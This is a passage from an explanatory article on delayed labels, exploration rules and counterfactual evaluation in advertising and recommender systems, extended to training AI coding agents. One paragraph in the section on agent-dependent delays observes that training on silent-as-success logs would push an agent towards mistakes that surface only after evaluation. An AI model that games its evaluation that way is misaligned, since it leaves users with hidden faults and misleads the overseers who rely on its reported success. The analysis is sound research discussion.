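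Another method makes the correction during training, using importance weights. If $p$ is the true success rate, each success counts $1+p$ times and each failure $(1-p)(1+p)$ times. In the example, 200 successes weighted at 1.2 count as 240 and 1,000 failures weighted at 0.96 count as 960, so the weighted success rate is 240 out of 1,200, or 20 per cent. Because the true $p$ is unknown, the system uses the model's current prediction instead. Ktena and colleagues prove that the expected gradient still moves this prediction towards the true rate. Gao and Yang worry that basing the weights on the model's own predictions may make training unstable, because the proof does not guarantee that noisy training will converge.

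A third method, positive-unlabelled learning, tries to undo the earlier mistake. When a click arrives, it takes the usual step for a success and also reverses the step that the fake negative caused. All three did well on stored data. Ktena and colleagues then ran them for a week on live traffic, against a model that used the ordinary log loss with no correction:

| Method | Cut in log loss compared with always predicting the average rate | Revenue per thousand ad requests | Click rate |
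|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.7% | baseline | baseline |
| Positive-unlabelled | 12.3% | +37.0% | +18.6% |
| Importance weights | 13.4% | +55.1% | +23.0% |
| $b/(1-b)$ | 13.4% | +54.4% | +23.2% |

The positive-unlabelled model diverged after two days, and its figures are from before then. Its loss can fall without limit when a flexible network assigns too high a probability to a success, and there was little sign of this in the stored data.

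The revenue gains are probably larger than a company would see in normal operation, because the experiment ignored advertisers' budgets and compared the corrected model with one that did not correct its labels. Each model also served only 1 per cent of traffic, so it trained mostly on results from ads that the existing production model had chosen. The test shows that the correction works on a stream of live data, but not how a corrected model behaves once it generates most of its own training data.

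The formula is also accurate only once the successes have arrived. If only 100 of the 200 clicks have come in, $b$ is 9.1 per cent and the formula gives 10 per cent, which is half the true rate. When traffic is steady this hardly matters, because late successes from older showings arrive at the same time and make up for the missing ones. A new campaign has no older showings, so the model underestimates its success rate at first. Chapelle's model handles new campaigns better because it accounts for how recent each example is.

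### Separate windows and separate clocks

Gao and Yang avoid guessing by training four sub-models, which predict conversions on day 1, day 2, days 3 to 7 and days 8 to 30. Each trains only when its window has closed, so all its labels are correct, and the four predictions add up to the predicted chance of converting within 30 days. The last sub-model is always a month out of date, but it covers only a small part of the conversions. They recommend choosing windows that hold similar numbers of conversions, because a sub-model with very few conversions to learn from may be unstable. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) uses the same idea, with windows chosen to suit the customer. Its first window lasts a day on a 12-day Criteo dataset and five minutes for two private customers whose slowest conversions took less than a day.

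At Kuaishou, the Chinese company behind the video app Kwai, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *TWICE*, use one short window and one long one. Each click enters training once, after the short window $o$, with a label for whether it has converted so far. The company wants to know the chance of conversion within the long window $v$. The two are related by

$$p_o = p_v\times F(o),$$

where $F(o)$ is the share of eventual conversions that arrive by age $o$. In the earlier example, 6.6 per cent of clicks have converted after two days, because $F$ is 0.33 and $p_v$ is 20 per cent. But 6.6 per cent would also fit an ad with a 7 per cent chance and very quick buyers. Recent clicks alone can't separate these cases, so the system needs another source of information about $F$.

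TWICE learns the delay distribution $F$ from arriving conversions, which come from clicks of many different ages. A simple histogram of their delays would be distorted by changes in the number of clicks. If a sale brought ten times the usual clicks yesterday, unusually many of today's conversions will come from day-old clicks, even though nobody is buying any faster. TWICE corrects for this by recording the predicted chance of conversion for each past click and calculating how many conversions each day's clicks should have produced. Recent clicks update only the model of $p_v$, and arriving conversions update only the model of $F$.

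In a live test on Kwai, TWICE raised revenue by 1.9 per cent and conversions by 2.1 per cent, and the company adopted it for all traffic. Twitter's gains were far larger, but they were measured against an uncorrected model, whereas Kwai already had a working conversion system. The method still assumes that similar clicks have a stable pattern of delays throughout the long window, which Li, Sha and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true of real traffic.

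### Purchases that customers return

A conversion may not be final either. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, study purchases on Taobao that customers later return for a refund. They predict the net conversion rate, the chance that a click leads to a purchase that the customer keeps:

$$\text{net conversion rate}=\text{conversion rate}\times(1-\text{refund rate}).$$

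Delayed purchases and delayed returns bias the estimate in opposite directions. The estimate is too low if the system counts people who will buy later as non-buyers, and too high if it counts purchases that will later be returned as final. Correcting for late purchases alone cannot fix both errors.

Luo and colleagues compared a model that predicts the net rate directly with one that predicts purchases and refunds separately and multiplies the results. The two ranked clicks almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.7514 and 0.7525. But the direct model was worse calibrated, with predictions 24 per cent too high in total, compared with 4 per cent for the separate model. They also found that items with higher conversion rates usually had lower refund rates, except in the group with the highest conversion rates, where refund rates rose again.

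### What delay costs in theory

Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization with Improved Guarantees*, separate the cost of delay from the cost of learning. They measure a result's delay by the number of further decisions the system faces before the result arrives, and add these up over all $T$ decisions to get the total delay $d_{\text{tot}}$. If each result supplies a gradient, the regret (the extra loss from not knowing the best weights at the start) grows no faster than

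$$\sqrt{T}+\sqrt{d_{\text{tot}}},$$

apart from constant factors. The first term is what learning would cost with immediate results. The second covers decisions that the system makes while results that would have changed its weights are still on their way. The method doesn't need to know the delays in advance.

Suppose a system makes $r$ decisions an hour for $H$ hours and every result comes $h$ hours late. Then $T$ is $rH$, each result waits through $rh$ decisions, and $d_{\text{tot}}$ is about $r^2hH$. Dividing the regret by the number of decisions gives

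$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{rH}}+\sqrt{\frac{h}{H}}.$$

More traffic shrinks the first term but does not change the second. For an ad system that makes a million predictions an hour for 1,000 hours and gets results a day late, the first term is 0.00003 and the second is 0.15, so nearly all of the total comes from the delay.

If an agent gets only a score for what it did, with no gradient to show which direction would have been better, the first term of the regret becomes $T^{3/4}\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of quantities to learn. With 10 tasks an hour, the same 1,000 hours and only 100 quantities, that term is about 1.0 per task, while the delay term is still 0.15. These are upper bounds for bowl-shaped loss functions, and a neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped. But they suggest that an agent with few tasks and a single score for each would lose more from scarce information than from waiting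 a day for it.

The theory also assumes that every result eventually arrives and is correct. A fake negative breaks that assumption because the system has already trained on a wrong label.

### When silence looks like success

Some reactions to an agent arrive quickly, such as the accepted or rejected edits that reach Cursor within about an hour, but others take much longer. If a company logged an agent's tasks the way Twitter logged ads, the bias would be far larger than it is for rare clicks. The uncorrected estimate for an ad with a true click rate of 2 per cent is 1.96 per cent, but for an agent that succeeds on 60 per cent of its tasks it would be $0.6/1.6$, or 37.5 per cent.

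In much agent work, though, a task looks successful until someone reports a problem. A developer accepts a change that seems to work, and later a user finds a bug or a colleague reverts the change. A log of such work naturally records each task as a success at first and adds any failure later, so it initially overstates success instead of understating it.

| True success rate | Estimate if silence counts as failure | Estimate if silence counts as success |
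|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.96% | 50.5% |
| 60% | 37.5% | 71.4% |
| 95% | 48.7% | 95.2% |

Both columns assume that all the late results have arrived. Double entries distort the log only slightly when the late event is rare, so the starting label should be the common outcome. For either kind of log, engineers can correct the distortion with the formula $b/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the share of late entries.

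In software defect prediction, the late result is a bug rather than a click. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues trained models to predict which code changes would introduce bugs. In ten open-source projects, bugs took between one and 4,210 days to come to light, and the median for each project ranged from 15 to 416.5 days. The researchers labelled a change defective as soon as somebody found a bug in it, or clean after 90 days without one. If a bug turned up later, they trained the model on the change again with the new label, much as Twitter does with a late click. They chose 90 days as a compromise between wrong labels and outdated ones.

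Chapelle's formula also works here, with the probability of a bug in place of the probability of a purchase. If a change has a 10 per cent chance of containing a bug, and people take 90 days on average to find one, the chance is still 9.3 per cent after a week with no reports and 3.9 per cent after 90 days with none. A week without complaints is therefore only weak evidence that the code is sound.

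*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 pull requests (proposed code changes) that coding agents had written and popular open-source projects had merged. Within 30 days, 4.5 per cent received a fix that the researchers verified as a repair of that change. Agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing such a fix compared with human changes in the same projects. Half of the fixes expected in the 30 days came in the first week, so a one-week window would miss about half of them, and the projects in the earlier study suggest that more would follow after the month.

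### Accepted code that somebody later removes

Code that a developer accepts and later removes is like a purchase that the customer returns. By the same formula, if developers accept 80 per cent of an agent's changes and later remove 10 per cent of those, its net success rate is 72 per cent. Taobao's results suggest predicting acceptance and removal separately, since they take different amounts of time and have different causes. Several studies from 2026 support the idea that acceptance is not enough to judge an agent's code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that a successful merge does not reliably indicate good code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia, 2026) found that agents' changes in 182 projects needed maintenance about as often as human ones, but significantly more of that maintenance was to correct faults. The maintenance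 burden of agents' code was also heavier in projects that merged more changes without review.

A deleted line of code is harder to interpret than a refund, however, because it may only mean that the plan changed. *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 projects and found that people modified agents' code no sooner than human code, and for similar reasons. This conflicts with Xia's finding on corrections. Whether agents' code lasted longer depended on the agent, the date and how the comparison was made. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code: How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict* (2026) returns to the question.

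The choice of signal can reverse the ranking of agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often merged changes were reverted within 90 days. Changes by OpenAI's Codex had the lowest rate, 6.1 per cent, against 11.5 per cent for humans and 14.5 per cent for the agent Devin. Yet Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied. Both studies used public code from late 2024 to mid-2025, so they describe agents that companies have since replaced. Still, a company that trained on reverts would reinforce habits of Codex that training on verified fixes would discourage.

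Tracing a late result to its cause is also harder for AI agents than for ad systems. An ad system stores each conversion under the identifier of the click that led to it. For code, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first looked for later fixes that touched one of the same files, and found them after 22.9 per cent of agents' changes. Only about a fifth of those changes had a fix that repaired the change itself. A training system that relied on matching files alone would wrongly attribute many faults to the agent.

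### Delays that depend on the agent, and results that never come

Corrections for late conversions rely on a delay pattern that engineers can learn from past data. Some methods also assume that the pattern is the same for every action. The Google findings make this assumption doubtful in advertising, and it is even less plausible for agents. A crash on start-up is discovered within minutes, while a mistake in code that runs at the end of the tax year may go unnoticed for months.

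Suppose an agent can fix a problem with a quick patch or a redesign. Each satisfies the user 60 per cent of the time, but the patch's result is known the same day and the redesign's takes two weeks. If the system reads the log after one day and counts missing results as failures, the patch looks better. If it counts them as successes, the method whose faults take longer to find looks better. Training on those assumed successes would push the agent towards mistakes that surface after the log is read, and the delay pattern measured before training would then no longer apply.

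Advertising engineers sometimes avoid waiting by predicting the final outcome from early signs. *DMRL* (2026) describes this as the main alternative to correcting late labels. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) applies it within a single long coding task, scoring unfinished attempts by how likely they are to succeed. When two attempts were compared, the early scores matched the final result on which was better only 60 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Training on the early scores still produced comparable agents, and the paper recommends them as a supplement to final tests. But in that experiment, a test eventually showed whether each attempt had succeeded, so a company could check its early scores against the result.

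Many real tasks never get such a verdict. A person who throws away a bad summary or quietly rewrites a function may leave no record that the agent failed. Kraishan's method identified reverts from the messages developers attach to changes, so it missed silent rewrites. Positive-unlabelled learning allows for missing labels, but its usual form assumes that the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Users who complain about an agent are unlikely to be a random sample of those it failed.

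Waiting does not help when users never report some failures. Suppose an agent fails on 40 per cent of 1,000 tasks and users report half of the failures. The company receives 200 failure reports and never receives one for the other 800 tasks, although a quarter of those also failed. The log would look the same if the agent had failed on 20 per cent of tasks and users had reported every failure.

The company could tell these cases apart by checking a random sample of the silent tasks. Among 100 of them, it would find about 25 failures in the first case and none in the second. An AI judge might do some of the checking. The one that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used agreed with a human reviewer about as well as two humans agreed with each other, but it was deciding whether a later fix repaired the earlier change. A silent task has no later fix, so the reviewer has to find the fault without one.

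## Why do they sometimes show options they do not expect to be best?

A system gets results only for the options it shows. Suppose a site can show ad A or ad B to the same kind of visitor. A has had 120 clicks in 1,000 showings and B none in 5. A greedy system, which always picks the option with the best record, estimates a click rate of 12 per cent for A and zero for B, so it shows A. A's estimate may drift down, but it can never reach zero because the 120 clicks stay in the record. So B never appears again, and its estimate stays at zero.

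Five showings are very little evidence. If B's true click rate were 20 per cent, the chance of no clicks in the first five showings would be $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent. In those cases the greedy system would permanently lose 8 clicks in every 100 showings. The loss would not be visible in its log, since its predictions for A would be accurate.

Exploitation means picking the option with the best record, while exploration means picking an uncertain option to learn about it. Engineers have several rules for deciding when to explore.

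### Three ways to give B another chance

The simplest rule is ε-greedy. With a small probability ε the system picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the best one so far. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) calls this unguided exploration, because the random choices ignore the data already collected. Suppose ε is 10 per cent and there are two ads, with A ahead of B. B then gets 5 per cent of the showings, or about 50 of the next 1,000. If B's true click rate is 20 per cent, those 50 produce about 10 clicks. Counting its 5 earlier showings, which produced none, B's estimate rises to 10 in 55, or 18 per cent, and the system switches to B. But if B is a bad ad, it keeps getting 5 per cent of the showings unless the engineers lower ε over time.

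An upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) adds to each estimate a margin for how far too low it might be, and picks the option with the highest total. In their 2011 simulations, Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, used the total

$$\frac{k}{m}+\frac{\sqrt{2kL}}{m}+\frac{2L}{m},\qquad L=\tfrac12\ln t,$$

where $k$ is the option's clicks, $m$ its showings and $t$ the showings of all options together. Here $L$ is about 3.46. A's total is 12 per cent plus a margin of 3.6 points, or 15.6 per cent, and B's is 138 per cent. A bound above 100 per cent only means that five showings have ruled nothing out. The system therefore shows B, and keeps showing it until it has had 45 showings without a click, when its total falls below A's.

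Because $L$ grows slowly with $t$, the rule still shows B now and then. If B never gets a click and A's click rate stays at 12 per cent, the rule shows B about 70 times in the first 10,000 showings and about 93 times in the first 100,000. With ε at 10 per cent, the random rule would show B 500 times in the first 10,000 and 5,000 times in the first 100,000.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each option's true rate. For every visitor, it draws one random value from each distribution and shows the option with the highest draw. If every rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the distribution after $S$ clicks and $F$ showings without a click is the Beta distribution with parameters $S+1$ and $F+1$. A's distribution is narrow, with nearly all its draws between 10 and 14 per cent. B's is wide, with 5 per cent of its draws above 39 per cent. B's draw is higher than A's 46 per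 cent of the time.

The table gives the chance that each rule shows B to the next visitor, if B keeps failing and A's record stays the same:

| Rule | B has 0 clicks in 5 | 0 in 20 | 0 in 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| UCB | 100% | 100% | 0%, for now |
| Thompson sampling | 46% | 7% | 0.3% |

Thompson sampling shows B so many times partly because it starts by treating a 90 per cent click rate as just as likely as a 2 per cent one. If the people running the site knew that most of their ads got about 2 per cent, they would start from that instead, and the system would stop showing B sooner.

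### Tests at Yahoo

In 2009 the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page highlighted one news article at a time, from a small pool that editors refreshed every hour. The site had little time to find out which readers liked which article. Li and colleagues built LinUCB, which applies the UCB rule to a model of the reader as well as the article. It picks the article $a$ with the highest value of

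$$x^\top\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x},$$

where $x$ lists facts about the reader, $\theta_a$ holds the article's weights, and $A_a$ summarises the readers who have already seen the article. The first term is the estimated click rate and the second is the bonus for uncertainty. If $x$ were just the number 1, $A_a$ would be one more than the number of showings $n$, and the bonus would be $\alpha/\sqrt{n+1}$. With real facts about readers, the bonus is large when few similar people have seen the article, even if many others have.

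Researchers tested LinUCB on a log of more than 33 million visits in which Yahoo had shown articles at random. The test replayed the visits one at a time. If the algorithm chose the article the visitor had seen, it learned whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, the test skipped the visit. Because the original choices were random, the remaining visits were a fair sample. Each algorithm explored on one group of visitors and showed a separate group the article with the highest estimated click rate at that point.

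In that second group, LinUCB's click rate was 12.5 per cent higher than that of plain ε-greedy. Most of this gain came from using facts about the reader, since LinUCB's lead shrank to 1.5 per cent when ε-greedy used the same facts. The exploration rule mattered more among the visitors used for exploration, where LinUCB got 26 per cent more clicks than ε-greedy with the same facts. It also mattered when data was scarce. With 1 per cent of the data to learn from, a version of LinUCB that shares some weights between articles beat the matching ε-greedy by 10 per cent.

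Chapelle and Li tested Thompson sampling on display ads, using real pages and ads but simulated clicks, so that they knew each ad's true click rate. Each page had 1,364 eligible ads on average. They measured regret, the click rate lost by not always showing the best ad. Regret was 3.72 per cent for Thompson sampling at its best setting, 4.14 per cent for LinUCB, 5.00 per cent for the greedy system and 31.95 per cent for random choice.

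The greedy system did much better than the example of ads A and B would suggest. Chapelle and Li think it tried different ads by accident because the visitors and pages kept changing. The best ε-greedy setting, which showed a random ad 1 per cent of the time, was hardly better, at 4.98 per cent. Most ads are a poor match for any given page, so showing random ones lost about as much as it gained.

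Delayed results increase regret more for UCB than for Thompson sampling. Chapelle and Li simulated a million decisions and delivered the results either one by one or in batches of 1,000. Batching multiplied UCB's regret by about nine and Thompson sampling's by about six and a half. UCB repeats the same choice until the next batch arrives, even if that choice is a poor one, while Thompson sampling's random draws vary its choices between batches.

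### A measure of uncertainty that costs almost nothing

All these rules except ε-greedy need an estimate of the model's uncertainty. For Google's 2013 ad model, standard confidence intervals would have required inverting a matrix with billions of rows, so McMahan and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the learning rates the model already stored for each feature.

Those rates are highest for rarely seen features, and a feature's rate is also the most that one more example can change its weight. Adding up the rates of the features present therefore gives the most that a single new example could move the model's total for this ad:

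$$u(x)=\sum_i \eta_i x_i.$$

With the rates worked out earlier, an ad has a score of about 0.02 if the model has seen each of its ten features 10,000 times. If three of the ten have appeared only once, the score is about 0.21, eleven times as high. Calculating the score takes about as long as making the prediction.

McMahan and colleagues needed to know the true click rates to check the score, so they trained one model on real data, treated its predictions as the truth, and generated artificial clicks from them. They then trained a second model on those clicks. Its errors were larger where the score was higher, and the score did about as well as comparing 32 models trained on random parts of the data, which takes far more computation. They tested the score's accuracy but give no results for exploration guided by it.

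### Why ordinary A/B tests miss the benefit

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains why A/B tests of exploration on video and shopping sites often show no gain or a small loss. Suppose half the users get some unfamiliar videos and the other half get only the usual recommendations. When the first group discovers a good video, its clicks go into the record that both groups share, and the system starts recommending that video to everyone. Both groups then benefit, but only the first was shown the bad unfamiliar videos, so the test can miss the benefit of exploration.

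The benefit of exploration also takes months to appear, and a small test can hardly produce it. If only 5 per cent of users are shown exploratory recommendations, and these are spread across all the videos on a large site, few videos get enough views to change how the system ranks them.

Su and colleagues therefore split the videos as well as the users. In their test on a short-video service with billions of users, they randomly assigned a share of the videos to each group, and users saw only their own group's videos. Each group's share of videos matched its share of users. For example, 5 per cent of users explored 5 per cent of the videos, the same rate as if all users explored all videos. Each creator's videos stayed in one group because the success of one might help the others.

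The control group got the ordinary system, while the other group also had some slots reserved for new and little-seen videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it was no longer eligible for those slots and could appear only through the ordinary ranking. Su and colleagues counted only the reactions after that point, so the extra exposure could not directly inflate the count.

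| Positive reactions after exploration ended | Period | Extra videos reaching this level, compared with no exploration |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 53.8% |

The gain stayed near 50 per cent even for videos with more than 10 million positive reactions. It would have shrunk at these higher levels if the reserved slots had mainly turned up mediocre videos. The gap in the seven-day counts also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group went on to make more videos that succeeded.

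Having more successful videos does not necessarily make users happier, so Su and colleagues tested this separately. For four weeks, they removed a random part of the pool for some users while keeping the number of ranked candidates the same. A survey-based model was used to predict how many daily users had a satisfying experience. That number fell significantly, and the drop grew over the four weeks, roughly in proportion to the loss of videos with an established following. This makes it plausible that exploration eventually benefits users, but the evidence is indirect, because removing videos at random is not the same as failing to discover them. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit of a larger pool may level off.

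Another experiment compared two models, one trained only on data from users who got exploratory recommendations and the other only on data from users who did not. Both made recommendations in the same greedy system. Over three months, users were more satisfied with the model trained on exploratory data, and its lead kept growing. An ordinary A/B test would not have shown this either, since both groups normally share one model.

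### What it costs, and who pays

The loss from exploring can be very small. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube system that applies a simplified LinUCB to new videos. It groups users by interest and tries each video only on groups it might suit. In one experiment, the researchers divided tens of millions of recent videos into ten slices and assigned one slice to 6 per cent of users for exploration. More videos reached each level of exposure they checked, while user engagement fell by only 0.05 per cent.

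Yi and colleagues used a smaller group to find good new videos quickly. They showed exploratory recommendations to at most 2 per cent of traffic, and the other 98 or 99 per cent saw only the videos that had done well. In one version, engagement fell by 0.16 per cent in the exploring group and rose by 0.08 per cent among everyone else. In another, it fell by 0.19 per cent and rose by 0.15 per cent. Adjusted for group size, the gain was roughly 40 to 50 times the loss. The system often reshuffled the exploring group, so no user stayed in it for long.

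Recent work has mostly tried to make exploration less wasteful. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter at Google that skips users whose predicted satisfaction with a new video is more than two standard deviations below the video's own average. For example, if 30 of a video's first 100 viewers liked it, its estimated average is about 30 per cent and the cut-off about 21 per cent, so the system would not show it to someone with a predicted 15 per cent. In a live test that split users and videos, the filter cut exploratory showings by 20 per cent and still enlarged the pool of recommendable videos by 10 per cent.

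*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measures the gain from showing new content on Pinterest without splitting both users and items. Pinterest has three main ways of finding content, each drawing on several pools, so splitting them all would cost too much. Users who see only a slice of the content also have a worse experience, which distorts the measurement and limits how many tests can run at once. Instead, one group of users sees only items that existed before the test began. The other group also gets new items but loses the same number of items at random, which keeps the two pools the same size. Between 2024 and 2025, the gain in successful visits from new content grew by 24 per cent in North America and 49 per cent elsewhere.

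Bonuses for uncertain items accounted for only part of the gain in engagement with little-explored items. On the pages that suggest related items, giving the ranking model better information raised engagement with such items by 18.5 per cent, and a separate pool for them raised it by 16.9 per cent. A simple UCB bonus added 3.1 per cent, and a more refined one a further 5.3 per cent. Gudmundsson and colleagues had found that their models underestimated new items, and a model that predicts them correctly needs less deliberate exploration. In search, where irrelevant results annoy people, an item gets a bonus only if it is relevant enough to the query.

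### Sampling is not exploration

A language model's attempts at the same task also usually vary, because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. But those probabilities do not distinguish actions that have been tried from actions that have not. If a coding agent has a 99 per cent chance of patching a function and a 1 per cent chance of rewriting it, it will try the rewrite about once in 100 tasks, whether rewrites have failed a thousand times before or nobody has ever tried one. UCB and Thompson sampling would try the rewrite much more readily if it were untested.

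Researchers have tested language models on bandit problems like the choice between ads A and B, giving them the results so far in the prompt. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a worse option unless the prompt told them to explore, and that even then they had trouble when the options were close. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models are biased by the meaning they already attach to the options. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found models more useful when there are too many possible actions to try, as with all the possible answers to a question. A model can then suggest a few good candidates for an ordinary bandit algorithm to choose among.

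Some recent agents use the bandit rules directly. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) uses language models to carry out a method related to Thompson sampling for tasks with many steps, and reports that the resulting agent explores well, unlike other recent agents. *OLIVIA* (2026) adds learnable weights to the part of an agent that scores possible actions, along with a LinUCB-style bonus for actions whose value is uncertain. It points out that an agent's notes about its past mistakes don't provide a comparable measure of its uncertainty.

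Exploration could also reduce the number of human judgements that training needs. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Google language model with 9 billion weights on choices between pairs of answers. The standard method collects all the choices before training. Their method updated the model after every 64 questions and chose which answers to compare using estimates of its own uncertainty. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the standard method achieved with 200,000. They project a thousandfold reduction in the number of choices needed once their method has a million, but this is an extrapolation.

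Updating continuously also improved on the standard method, so some of the saving came from that rather than from exploring. The choices came from another model that imitates human raters, and it judged every pair at once and for free, which real users of an agent would not do.

### Where could an agent explore safely?

Exploration is riskier for an agent than for a video site because some of an agent's mistakes are permanent. UCB in particular favours the options the system knows least about, such as ad B, whose bound came out at 138 per cent. An agent that used UCB without limits would start with the commands it had never run. A possible remedy, similar to Pinterest's minimum relevance for search results, is to decide first which actions are acceptable and explore only among them.

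An agent could decide whether to explore based on whether it can undo the action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file, those that another action can reverse, and those that can't reasonably be reversed. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes similar classes. An agent can explore freely with the first two kinds, but for the third it should use its best-tested methods or leave the action to a person.

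Software can also make more actions reversible. *Planarian* (2026) saves the state of the machine that an agent works on, so the agent can try several approaches without one interfering with another and can undo mistakes. A coding agent could try both the patch and the rewrite on copies of the program, run the tests on each, and change the real program only once. But the user sees only one version, so the company learns how the other did on the tests, not how the user would have liked it.

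Drafts can fill some of that gap. An agent can offer two short plans for a change and learn which one the user prefers before it does any work. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a similar agent, which tests its guess about what the user wants with a proposal before committing to it. On a film-recommendation task, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time within 20 proposals, compared with at most 42 per cent for methods that rely on prompting alone. People can reject twenty films quickly, but a developer would need days to review twenty code changes, so an agent can ask a person to judge only a few candidates, and they should be short.

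A company that tests exploration in its agents will also run into the leak that Su and colleagues describe. If half its customers get an exploring agent and the lessons go into a shared model, the other half get the improvement too. Agents have no pool of videos to split, but the company can copy the experiment that split the training data. It would train two models on separate sets of tasks and compare them later.

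YouTube could spread the losses from exploration by reshuffling which users saw exploratory recommendations, because no user lost much. Spreading losses this way doesn't work when they are rare and large. If one exploratory action in 10,000 did $50,000 in damage, the average cost would be only $5 an action, but one customer would bear the whole $50,000. So exploration with serious risks needs the customer's consent, and someone has to agree beforehand to pay for the damage.

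Who should pay for an agent's exploration depends on who benefits from it. If an agent explores within one firm's code and the lessons stay there, that firm benefits and can reasonably decide how much risk to accept. If the lessons go into a model that every customer uses, the firm takes the risk but its competitors benefit too. The company that sells the agent should then cover the cost, for example by running the extra attempts on its own machines or by charging less to customers who agree to them.

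## Can a system learn from choices made by an earlier version of itself?

Much of the data a company could learn from was logged by a system it has since replaced. These logs contain results only for the ads the old system chose, and it chose them based on factors that also affect whether people click.

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, give an example from Microsoft's search engine Bing, which can show several ads above the search results. They asked whether the model's click estimate for the second ad should take account of how attractive the top ad is. They took 2,000 pages where the model gave the top ad less than a 15 per cent chance of a click and 2,000 where it gave 15 per cent or more, and counted clicks on the second ad:

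| Estimate for the top ad | Click rate of the second ad, all pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Across all pages, an attractive top ad seems to help the ad below it. But when the pages are split into two groups by the second ad's estimated click rate, it seems to hurt the second ad in both. The likely reason is that people searching for something to buy click more on every ad, and their searches get high estimates for both ads. The split roughly separates these shoppers from other people. An unmeasured cause could reverse the result again.

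Even with a correct answer, the engineers would not know what to do. A model that took the top ad into account would lower its estimates for second ads on shopping searches. Many of those ads would then miss the minimum score for a place above the results and move to the side of the page, where fewer people notice them. Bottou and colleagues expect that the more accurate model would probably lose clicks and money.

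### Reweighting the old choices

The problem is much easier if the old system chose at random with known probabilities. Suppose it showed ad X 90 per cent of the time and ad Y 10 per cent, and the company wants to estimate how a system that shows each ad half the time would perform. It should count each showing of X 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times and each showing of Y 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. These are importance weights, like the ones that corrected for discarded searches. The method is called inverse-probability weighting because it divides by the old probability.

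Suppose X got 90 clicks in 900 showings and Y got 20 in 100. The click rate in the log is 11 per cent. After weighting, X's clicks count as 50 and Y's as 100, which makes 150 clicks in 1,000 showings, or 15 per cent. This is the average of X's 10 per cent and Y's 20 per cent, which is the correct rate for a system that shows X and Y equally often.

The estimate is right on average because the old probabilities cancel. If $\beta(a)$ is the old policy's probability of action $a$, $\pi(a)$ the new policy's and $r(a)$ the average result, then the expected weighted result is

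$$\sum_a \beta(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}\,r(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a),$$

which is what the new policy would get. The old system may even favour Y for shoppers, provided that it records the probability it used for each search.

Weighting the clicks makes the estimate noisier. Y's 20 clicks supply two-thirds of the weighted total, so five more clicks by chance would raise the estimate from 15 to 17.5 per cent. The company needs about four times as many showings to match the precision of running the new system. If the old system had shown Y only 1 per cent of the time, each of Y's clicks would count 50 times, and the company would need about 40 times as many showings as it would by running the new system.

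If the old system never showed Y, the method fails. Each showing of X counts 0.5 times, so the estimate is 5 per cent and leaves out Y's contribution. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that collecting more records from the old policy doesn't guarantee that the estimate approaches the truth. A simple check is to average the weights, which should come to 1 for any new policy, as *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) explains. Here they average 0.5, so half of the new policy's choices have no counterpart in the log.

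Bottou and colleagues use the missing share to calculate a range for the new system's click rate. The rate on the unseen half must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so the overall rate lies between 5 and 55 per cent. They also drop the examples with the largest weights, which come from actions the old system took very rarely, and widen the range to allow for them. If most of the uncertainty comes from dropped or missing examples, the engineers should randomise more widely. If it comes from the small size of the sample, they need only collect data for longer.

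### What Bing's random reserves could predict

Bing places an ad above the search results only if its score meets a minimum called the reserve, so a higher reserve means fewer prominent ads. The usual way to choose a reserve is to run an A/B test for each candidate value, and Bottou and colleagues say each test typically takes a couple of months.

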